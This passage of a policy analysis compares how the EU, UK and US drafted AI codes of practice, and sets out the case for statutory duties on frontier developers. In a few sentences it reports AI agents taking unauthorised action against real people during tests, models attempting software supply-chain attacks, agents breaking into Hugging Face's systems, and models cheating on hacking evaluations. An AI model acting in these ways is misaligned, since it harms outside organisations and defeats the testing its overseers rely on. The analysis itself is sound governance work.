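Nine of the 13 worked or studied at universities, and none of their biographies lists a developer as a current employer. Some of the vice-chairs had more practical backgrounds. Alexander Zacherl had worked at DeepMind and then helped to build the technical research team at the UK AI Safety Institute. Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded the institute as a government adviser.

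Some critics thought the selection underrepresented industry. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Padova and Thess called it "academically skewed" and worried that the drafters would give too little weight to practical experience. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise.

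The complaint about practical experience is partly justified. A professor can understand a test well without knowing how a company fits it into a release schedule. But the people who know this best mostly work for developers, so the AI Office could hardly have appointed them without breaking its rule on financial interests. It tried to gather their knowledge through meetings instead.

The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help with the process. In June 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the two consultancies of conflicts of interest. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, described by Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they pointed out that Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI products and had won a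 "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Intellera belonged to the Accenture group, which sells generative AI services.

The complaint was about the contract and did not accuse the chairs of anything. How much it matters depends on what the consultants did. The call described their work as logistical and administrative, but one of its examples was "consolidating inputs". A consultant who summarizes several hundred comments partly decides which of them the chairs notice. Padova and Thess, writing from the industry's side, had already warned in their IAPP article against letting consultants screen comments and draw conclusions from them.

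### Working groups, plenaries and provider workshops

The plenary, the full body of participants, first met online on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 people attending. The public could read the drafts but not watch the meetings, which were open only to people the AI Office had accepted.

Participants then chose one or more of four working groups:

- transparency and copyright, covering duties that apply to all providers;
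- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures to reduce those risks; and
- risk management and governance inside companies.

The last three groups dealt only with the most capable models. For each draft, all the groups met online to discuss the text. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) explains that participants could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in live polls. Participants could also send written comments afterwards, and the chairs reported the discussions to the plenary.

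Alongside the groups, the chairs held workshops for providers alone. The AI Office justified these in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by saying that providers are the code's main addressees. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Participants spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary.

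This arrangement lets a developer speak more freely than it would in front of 1,000 people. Other participants learn roughly what was argued but not which company argued it, and a summary might leave out the detail they need to reply. Whether the workshops gave developers an unfair advantage is a separate dispute.

National governments and other public bodies had their own channels. The chairs briefed the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament in December 2024, and foreign AI safety institutes and international organisations such as the OECD attended as observers.

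### Three drafts and a final text

The drafting took place in rounds of very different lengths.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Days to comment | Days until the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 | 57 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |

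The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, which the chairs used for the first draft. They received 354 written submissions on that draft and 336 on the second. By the end, the European Commission counted over 1,600 written submissions, 40 workshops and more than 1,400 participants, including representatives of member states. If that total includes the opening consultation, roughly 500 submissions came in on the third draft or outside the main rounds.

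These figures measure effort better than influence. They count a trade association's joint paper and one academic's note as one submission each, and they count a participant who followed every meeting the same as one who followed only one.

The first draft contained open questions for participants, and the second added more detail and some early performance indicators. For the third, the chairs published a summary and an interactive website to make commenting easier. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), they also planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and downstream companies, which until then had no workshops like those held for providers.

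The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission told Euronews (2025) that it had received requests to extend the consultations. But the chairs published no fourth draft in those months, so the longest stretch of drafting was also the hardest for the public to follow. Once the final code was out, outsiders could compare it with the third draft, but they could no longer ask the chairs to change it.

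### Too little time for too many voices

The most common complaint was lack of time. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, objected that participants had only ten days for the first draft. The dates allowed two calendar weeks, or ten working days. The paper also called it unreasonable to request comments on the second draft over the Christmas holidays, and doubted that the experts could take account of hundreds of replies in two weeks.

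The chairs took three weeks to produce the second draft. They had 354 submissions to consider, or about 17 a day, while also preparing for meetings with the AI Board and Parliament. They could divide the material between groups, but they could not reply carefully to each argument. The later rounds were slower, and the third draft came out about three weeks late.

The AI Office could fairly answer that it had not chosen the deadline. According to the call for applicants, the process had to be "efficient and streamlined" because the Act allowed only nine months from its entry into force. CCIA itself accepted that the timetable came from the Act, and blamed a hasty political agreement. Officials later chose to miss the deadline, which suggests that they would rather consult more than finish on time, but the delay left companies little more than three weeks to read the final code before their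 duties began.

In their IAPP article, Padova and Thess argued that "falsely equating all views" could ruin the code, especially if some of those views had no basis in technical reality. A group of 1,000 can easily produce a text that avoids offending anyone but gives no useful guidance. The AI Office responded by having the chairs draft the code, and they did not have to decide issues by how many participants held each view. Under the call, they were expected to reflect the different submissions "as far as possible" while still producing a convincing way to apply the law.

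That answer requires a lot of trust in the chairs' judgement. If they reject an argument because it is wrong, the process has worked, but the person who made the argument may see only that it had no effect. Publishing an explanation of the main choices would help both sides tell a reasoned rejection from an oversight.

CCIA also objected to the breadth of the process, saying that the first draft revived ideas legislators had already rejected, such as compulsory third-party assessment. An open drafting process does give people whose proposals failed in the legislature a second chance. The Commission replies that the Code only helps providers meet obligations already in the Act. This is legally correct, but less reassuring to a company that wants the easier route to compliance and has to accept the Code's terms to get it.

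Some participants were much happier. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* says the non-profit joined all four working groups, commented on several drafts and found most of its recommendations in the final text. It also praises the drafters for responding to feedback at each stage. According to the CADE Project's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, members of the Parliament's working group on the Act thought the drafting had balanced the concerns of industry and civil society despite considerable pressure from lobbying and geopolitics. Both groups had reasons to welcome a finished code, so their approval is weaker evidence than a point-by-point account of which comments the chairs accepted.

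### Were providers outnumbered?

Providers of general-purpose models made up about 4 per cent of participants at the first plenary. CSIS put the rest of industry at 21 per cent, and academics and individual experts at more than two thirds. CCIA called the balance "highly problematic" because providers know the technology best and would have to apply the code. Padova and Thess wanted providers to have a more prominent role. In their earlier paper, which CCIA had commissioned, they had urged the AI Office to distinguish providers' comments clearly from everyone else's.

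Padova and Thess also argued that Article 56 gives providers a higher status, because it refers to them participating in the drawing-up of a code, whereas others may "support the process". The wording supports this reading to some extent. But they also wrote that providers "are to be invited", when the Act only allows the AI Office to invite them. The same article also requires officials to consider the interests of everyone concerned.

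Providers were better represented than their 4 per cent share of participants suggests. That share was about 40 of roughly 1,000 participants, and only 22 companies have since signed all or part of the Code. Because there are few providers in the world, their share could rise much further only if the AI Office turned other people away. Participants also did not vote on the text, so a chair could accept one provider's point over the objections of 100 academics if the provider had better evidence.

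The AI Office responded mainly with provider workshops, where providers met the chairs in every drafting round in addition to taking part in the plenary. Padova and Thess thought a single dedicated group was too little. CSIS, by contrast, expected the most important exchanges to take place in that group, making the other groups less relevant.

The percentage does not show which of them was right. The providers' stronger complaint is that academic drafters might not recognise a sound practical objection. The drafters also could not make a company show them the records behind its objection. The AI Office itself could not demand information from providers until August 2026, more than a year after the Code was finished.

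### What signing does, and where the Code stands now

The experts' Code makes it easier for signatories to show compliance, and it is also a reference point for companies that refuse to sign. Those companies must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the Code. Companies that don't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

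Signatories can leave out chapters, as xAI did, and can withdraw at any time. Signing does not guarantee that a company complies with the law, since the Code, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute site, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories still putting the measures in place as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the Act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

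The July 2025 text still stands, and the work has moved to interpreting it. The taskforce of signatories discussed the chapters on safety and copyright at its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a long legal analysis of a single commitment that 13 experts had settled quickly. The commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The analysis examines its wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers providers a checklist.

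The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. It will send any new text to the signatories and invite them to sign again. It has also said it may propose a "streamlined process" for updates, but it has not promised another plenary. If the next version came mainly out of talks with signatories, the revision would be closer to direct negotiation than the original open drafting was.

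Article 56 of the AI Act originally let the Commission strengthen a code by approving it through a formal legal act and giving it "general validity within the Union". Parliament removed this power in a 2026 law amending the Act, according to the legislative alert service BILL. The Commission still assesses whether codes are adequate, taking the AI Board's opinion into account.

### A second code by the same method

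The EU used broadly the same method for its code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office again chaired working groups and published drafts for comment. The code helps companies meet Article 50 of the Act, which requires, among other things, machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text.

Over 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to the Article 50 code, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. That is about eight times as many as have signed the general-purpose code. The difference is weak evidence of whether companies have come to like the method, because Article 50 applies to many more of them, including businesses that use AI systems built by others.

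## The view that a public technical body should draft and industry should comment

The academics who drafted the EU code were unpaid and could not make a developer show them its records. Some governments employ technical staff who test frontier models themselves. On this view, those staff should write the first draft of a code from their own evidence, and companies should comment on it along with everyone else. The UK has gone furthest in this direction. It has a finished code on cyber security and, since October 2026, a plan for best practice at frontier developers.

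### The case for drafting from test results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models from several competing companies. Each developer knows its own models best, but AISI can compare models from different developers. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July 2026 AISI found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities. AISI also found that how capable an AI agent appears depends on how much computing power it may use during a test.

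The second finding would help in drafting the hypothetical 20-day measure. Suppose a developer accepts the 20 days but wants a tight limit on computing power, which it describes as a minor practical matter. Officials with no testing experience might agree, but AISI's staff would know that the limit could hide some of the model's capabilities.

The AI Security Institute has argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that AI safety institutes can bring together a country's AI experts while being part of its government, and concludes that they are particularly well placed to help write international standards. The institutes were about a year old at the time, so the paper's argument is based more on their design than on their record.

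Writing first also gives officials a bargaining advantage. In direct talks, the 20-day measure enters the text only if companies agree to it, but once it is in a published draft, it stays unless somebody persuades officials to remove it. Officials' mistakes stay in the same way, so the method works only if they read the comments with some willingness to admit they were wrong.

### How the UK drafted its cyber security code

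The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the first draft of the UK's AI cyber security code. According to the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, DSIT started from guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, had published in November 2023 with American and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries had endorsed those guidelines.

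DSIT then commissioned a risk assessment, a review of existing research and a survey of 350 British organisations. It also had researchers map the recommendations that companies and other governments had already made. Industry therefore had some influence before the consultation opened, but mostly through documents that anyone could read.

None of these studies involved testing frontier models. The code sets basic security requirements for all kinds of AI, and its drafters could learn most of what they needed from security specialists and published research. The code is good evidence of what happens when officials write the first draft, but much weaker evidence of what a testing body could add.

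The call for views opened on 15 May 2024 with a complete draft of 12 principles. DSIT planned to close it after eight weeks, on 10 July, but kept it open until 9 August. Respondents had 86 days, compared with 14 to 27 days for each draft of the EU code. A general election in July brought in a new government, which kept the plan.

### Who replied

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) records 123 responses, 68 per cent of them from organisations. Most of the individuals were security or IT professionals (44 per cent) or academics (20 per cent). Of the 72 organisations that disclosed where they were based, 54 per cent were in the UK and 26 per cent in North America. Many responses came from trade bodies that each represented several members.

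DSIT did not report how many respondents build AI models, or how many build frontier models, so readers cannot tell whether developers and the companies that buy their products wanted different changes.

Four fifths of those who answered supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and between 83 and 90 per cent supported each principle, though few people would oppose a principle called "Secure your infrastructure". The disagreements were in the written answers, which only 27 to 65 people gave on any one question. DSIT acknowledged that many of the themes it identified came from a relatively small number of respondents.

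### What the comments changed

All 12 principles survived, some under new titles, and DSIT added a thirteenth.

| Stage | Principles in the January 2025 code |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluating threats and managing risks; 4. Human responsibility for AI systems |
| Development | 5. Protecting assets; 6. Securing infrastructure; 7. Securing the supply chain; 8. Documenting data, models and prompts; 9. Testing and evaluation |
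| Deployment | 10. Communication with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Security updates; 12. Monitoring the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Transferring or decommissioning models and training data |

Most of the changes were to the detailed provisions under each principle, where "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who follows the code and "should" marks a recommendation. After the consultation, DSIT made it a requirement for developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a customer check that a component is genuine. It also changed the ability to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation.

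DSIT made the provisions on testing less specific after some respondents called them too prescriptive, especially as there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. It cut four provisions to two, which cover security testing by the organisations that run AI systems and the use of independent testers. It also removed fixed time periods from the provisions on staff training. The 20-day measure would probably have met the same objection, and DSIT might well have dropped it too.

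Other comments led to stricter terms. DSIT added provisions on re-evaluating released models and on evaluating model outputs. It also extended its definition of "developer" to people who adapt an existing model, to reflect how open-source AI works. Because DSIT usually attributed a change to "feedback" without identifying whose, the document does not show whether industry gained more than other respondents.

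A suggestion did not need many supporters to be adopted. Fewer than 15 per cent of those who proposed additions mentioned the end of a system's life, but DSIT made it the subject of the thirteenth principle, partly because the idea matched an international definition of the AI lifecycle that the UK already supported.

### What the government refused

Some respondents wanted the security requirements to be compulsory immediately. DSIT declined, citing the level of support for its own approach. It also rejected proposals on ethics, bias and safety as outside the code's scope. Officials had set that scope before the consultation began, so drafting first gave them as much of an advantage over campaigners as over companies.

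DSIT's reason for refusing to add more detail was weaker. It had asked whether the draft gave organisations enough detail to improve their security. Of those who answered, 45 per cent said yes, 32 per cent said no and 23 per cent did not know. DSIT described this as a majority in favour, although it was less than half. Even among those who said yes, the most common written comment was a request for more detail or guidance.

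DSIT also said it did not want the code to be prescriptive, which is a more defensible reason. It commissioned Kainos, a private IT company, to write a separate guide to help organisations implement the code, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.

These decisions show how much freedom the drafter keeps. DSIT relied on numbers when it refused to make the code compulsory, but it accepted the end-of-life principle even though few people had asked for it. Both decisions may have been right, but officials who can choose between counting opinions and weighing arguments can justify almost any result. DSIT did publish the figures, so readers can find the mistake about the majority, whereas they cannot check the American framework of August 2026 in this way.

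The consultation did little to establish costs. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about financial and other effects, 62 per cent expected such effects, but very few supplied data even though DSIT had asked for it. Officials would need another method to find out whether a measure is affordable.

Before publishing the revised code, DSIT tested it with "close stakeholders" in industry and government, whom it did not name. The public saw the new wording only when it was final. Respondents had asked for a way to consult industry continually, and DSIT promised to explore this for future updates.

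### From code to standard

DSIT took the code and the guide to ETSI, the European standards body, because ETSI gives industry "a key role", publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast. Giving industry a key role is in tension with the view that it should only comment, since companies that had been commenting on the government's text could now help to write its successor.

ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. Both keep the code's structure of 13 principles, 12 of which date from the officials' draft of May 2024. The companies may have won changes of detail that matter to them, but the framework is still the one the government chose.

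### The AI Security Institute's plan for frontier developers

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute began something similar for frontier AI, an area where it has its own test results. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed the prime minister's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argued that AI's abilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while developers were still building a model.

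The statement sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. It therefore covers more of a company's private work than a code about finished products would. A rule for testing before release, like the invented measure, does not address harm that a model causes inside the company a month earlier.

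AISI chose these priorities and plans to work with developers and others to turn them into best practice, which standards bodies might draw on later. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and described its role as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort. Developers will help write the best practice, which gives them a larger role than they had in the cyber security code, where DSIT published a complete draft and decided which comments to accept.

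There are good reasons to be tentative, since a detailed code might be out of date before a standards committee had finished with it. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that AISI's director said in March 2025 that mature standards for current uses of AI should not be expected while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

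AISI has also had failures of its own. During one of its routine cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security and later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack. Its staff therefore know first-hand what can go wrong when testing a powerful model, but developers have a fair reason to question AISI's advice on containing one.

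Public institutes have moved faster on AI evaluation, their own speciality. In July 2026 a network of ten institutes, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes evaluate AI themselves, so they relied less on companies to tell them what was practical.

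### American drafts for public comment

The US used the same method for guidelines on AI misuse before it negotiated its 2026 framework in private. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft voluntary guidelines called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They covered how developers should anticipate, measure and reduce the risk of misuse, such as people using a model to build biological weapons or attack computer systems.

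The institute took comments until September 2024, published a second draft in January 2025, and took comments on that draft until March. The new version had more on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and on open models and companies other than the original developer. As in the UK, government staff decided the structure and outsiders proposed corrections.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In January 2026 the centre asked for public comment on how to secure AI agents, and NIST published draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. These documents dealt with security and measurement. The framework for frontier models, which places much greater demands on developers, went only to companies for comment, although the centre has a role in the testing under that framework.

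The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 Trump had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Morales 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

A more important change may be who directs the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre. The move could give technical staff more influence over policy, but it would also make it harder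 for them to publish a draft that the White House dislikes.

At least one developer, OpenAI, wants the centre to be stronger. In its 2026 policy framework, it proposed making the centre the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The commentary warned that the obligations OpenAI listed must be met in order and depend on prerequisites it did not state, so a government could not simply adopt the list and expect it to work.

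### Relying on developers for access

AISI can draft from its own evidence only if companies let it gather that evidence. It has no legal power to make companies share a model before release, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A developer that disliked the 20-day measure could, in principle, give AISI less access to its next model, and AISI would then have less evidence when it revised the measure.

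There is no public evidence that a developer has done this to influence a code. The known interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access returned after 17 days, just before AISI published its statement on best practice. That is short compared with a year of research, but it is longer than the whole comment period on the first draft of the EU code and could easily cover the last weeks before a model's release.

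The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually says that developers share their models because they benefit from doing so. Its director said in 2025 that developers wanted to learn about any dangers in their software, Hersey reported. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* similarly describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI as meant to inform governments and help the companies strengthen their systems. Both companies gave government testers access to their systems, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

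This is a convincing explanation of why a company would let AISI look for faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and a developer would generally rather have a government tester find those than have a criminal find them first. The explanation is less convincing as a reason to accept a code drafted by AISI. A company may welcome the institute's help in repairing its safeguards but still object to a rule from the institute that delays its product by four weeks.

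The AI Security Institute's published work is better evidence of its independence. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Its October investigation of Mythos 5 was also unflattering to Anthropic. The institute depends on these companies but has still published unfavourable findings about their models, though outsiders cannot know whether it has softened or withheld others.

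AISI could also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In 2026 it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If every leading developer refused it access, AISI could still study abilities that trail those of closed models by roughly that long. But it could not examine the newest models before release or see how companies protect them, which would be a serious loss for a code about practices during development.

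The UK government has defended the voluntary arrangement without ruling out a change. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, left open the possibility of putting pre-release testing into law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over access among the gaps in British policy. Such powers would protect AISI's access if a developer were displeased with it. They might have helped less in September, when American companies would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House.

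## The view that legal duties should come before codes

The AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Supporters of legal duties want to end this kind of reliance on developers' consent. They think a legislature should first decide what developers must do, and officials should then consult developers on how to do it. In late 2026, a House of Commons committee and Microsoft, itself a developer, both called for binding rules on frontier AI.

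### Consulting companies that cannot refuse

Because a company can refuse to sign a code, officials who want its signature have to find out what it will accept, and that may be much less than the public needs.

Suppose a statute required developers to give independent testers adequate time with each model, and required officials to set the period. A developer could still argue that 20 working days was too long, and present its release schedules as evidence. But it could no longer offer to sign a code in return for a 10-day period, because the duty would apply whether or not it signed. If it stayed silent, officials would set the period without its evidence, so it would have a reason to provide some.

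The EU already works partly this way, since the AI Act binds both the companies that signed the code and Meta, which did not. Bargaining continued because the Commission still wanted companies to sign.

Another argument concerns who should decide which risks society should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a hospital's computers, but they have no special authority to say how much of that risk patients should bear.

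### Ten gaps in the British arrangements

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praised the AI Security Institute (AISI) but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. It found that, while cooperation is voluntary, a developer can keep a new model from testers until its release or stay silent about an incident, and nobody has to act if officials and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

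That last weakness would remain even if access were perfect. Under the 20-day measure, testers might find on day 18 that a model helps novices break into power stations. The developer might disagree, release the model on day 21, and still comply fully with the measure.

The committee listed ten gaps, which fall roughly into four groups:

- On what is acceptable: no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
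- On finding out: no statutory powers of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers.
- On conduct before release: weak controls on training and on models in use inside companies, no required evidence of safety, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
- On what happens afterwards: no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and inadequate liability and redress.

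A good voluntary code could narrow several of these gaps, because developers can promise to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish safety evidence. But no voluntary code can give a government the power to stop a release, or give an injured person a right to compensation.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already found that the law gives large developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. Those organisations would have little chance to object if the government settled a code with developers alone.

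The Business Committee made recommendations for every gap. It wanted statutory powers to secure access, so another promise from developers would not be enough. It saw verification as a commercial opportunity as well as a safeguard, because Britain's testing expertise could make the country a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems.

It also thought five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

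The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could attach conditions to offering a model in Britain, but a developer that disliked them could launch late or not at all. A company loses more by leaving a market than by declining to sign a code, though perhaps not enough to deter one with most of its customers elsewhere. This is a good argument for the convention, on which the committee has called for evidence.

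The inquiry was itself a form of consultation with developers. At its first session in October, MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and senior officials. The companies had to answer their critics in public, which also made them much less likely to reveal an unreleased model's weaknesses than they would have been in a private meeting.

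### The government's response so far

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in early September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked whether he was considering new statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

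On 12 October the minister went further in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament. Narayan (2026) wrote that the government could not depend on developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their models. Yet the same statement described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, from whom AISI was supposed to be independent, to keep AISI's access to unreleased models. The talks succeeded, and AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

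Narayan also said the government might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI. Officials would discuss proposals with technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". This is close to putting legal duties before codes, as supporters of that view want, although the bill mainly protects essential services such as energy and water.

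The prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered Byrne in person on 30 November, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and using AI for good. Independent experts would check whether developers were managing risks effectively, and might work inside the companies. He said the principles drew on advice from AISI and on his conversations with leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some of these developers had told him intervention was needed.

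Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. Burnham was not formally replying to the report, and he presented his remarks as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20. A principle of verification also does not settle the difficult terms. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. A statute could specify what a developer may remove from such a report and who decides if the evaluator objects.

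### Microsoft's request for mandatory testing

In December Microsoft, itself an AI developer, called unprompted for a legal duty. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argued that it was time to make government testing of the most advanced models before release "mandatory under the rule of law". These models may have unfamiliar abilities and poorly understood risks, and governments have expertise and sensitive data that help in testing them. Developers would continue their own evaluations, and qualified third parties would carry out others.

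Microsoft wanted legislation to give governments further powers in advance. Governments could first demand more information or testing and then, if necessary, restrict computing power. Britain's voluntary arrangements do not require anyone to act when a test goes badly.

Microsoft wrote that governments should build on standards and practices already emerging in industry and bring that expertise into implementation "from the start". Under its proposal, governments would keep authority over requirements, oversight and the most important decisions. This is a sensible division of work, but it makes current industry practice the starting point. If most developers currently gave outside testers 10 days, for example, officials would begin with 10, and someone else would have to argue for 20.

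Microsoft may also have commercial reasons to prefer a law. A law binds competitors that would have ignored a code, and a large company can usually absorb the costs of compliance more easily than a small one. A duty limited to what Microsoft calls "frontier-defining models" would not apply to any developer slightly behind the leaders. Still, the proposal is evidence against the assumption that developers will accept only voluntary terms. Microsoft's support for a particular bill with a specified threshold would be stronger evidence.

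### What California's law leaves open

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), dates from 2025 and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the law, developers design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims.

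A year after the law passed, some basic choices about how to implement it were still unsettled. Ziosi et al. discuss which companies such policies should cover, how detailed a developer's published safety framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. These choices will affect how much work the law creates and how much the public learns from it, so companies have as much reason to lobby over them as over the wording of a code.

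Under the second choice, a legal duty may settle little. A developer's framework might promise outside testers "adequate time" with each model. Officials could accept that phrase, in which case the law would set no minimum, or insist on a number, which the developer would still choose. The voluntary EU code is more specific about how much time signatories' own evaluation teams should have, giving 20 business days as an example.

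The law does change what happens when a developer disagrees. A Californian developer can press officials to accept a shorter framework, but it cannot avoid the subject by declining to sign, as it could with a voluntary code.

### Slow laws and lasting mistakes

Britain's record supports the complaint that legislation is slow. Wired-Gov reported that in May 2024 the Commons science committee urged the next government to name any developers that had refused the early access to their models agreed at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. The government replied that AI-specific legislation was needed. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing. In November 2026 the Business Committee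 still listed the lack of powers over access as a gap.

American officials finished their voluntary framework in two months. But the British delay is weak evidence about how long a law must take, since ministers can postpone a bill for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. The delay does show that a government waiting for legal duties needs some arrangement in the meantime, especially for open-weight models, which are difficult to control once released.

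Legislating quickly is also risky. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. For example, if a statute set the testing period at 20 working days and experience later showed that some risks needed 60, legislators would have to amend it. Developers that had planned their releases around 20 days would probably oppose the change.

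The usual remedy is to put the duty in the statute and the number in a code that officials can revise. The EU chose this arrangement, and the Business Committee likewise said that regulation would have to become more flexible. But a broad duty leaves more to negotiate later, which is a drawback for anyone who wants less bargaining. A term like "adequate time" can adapt to new models, but a developer's lawyers can also dispute what it requires. A legislature can reduce this problem by setting a minimum that officials can raise, as long as it has good enough evidence to choose that minimum.

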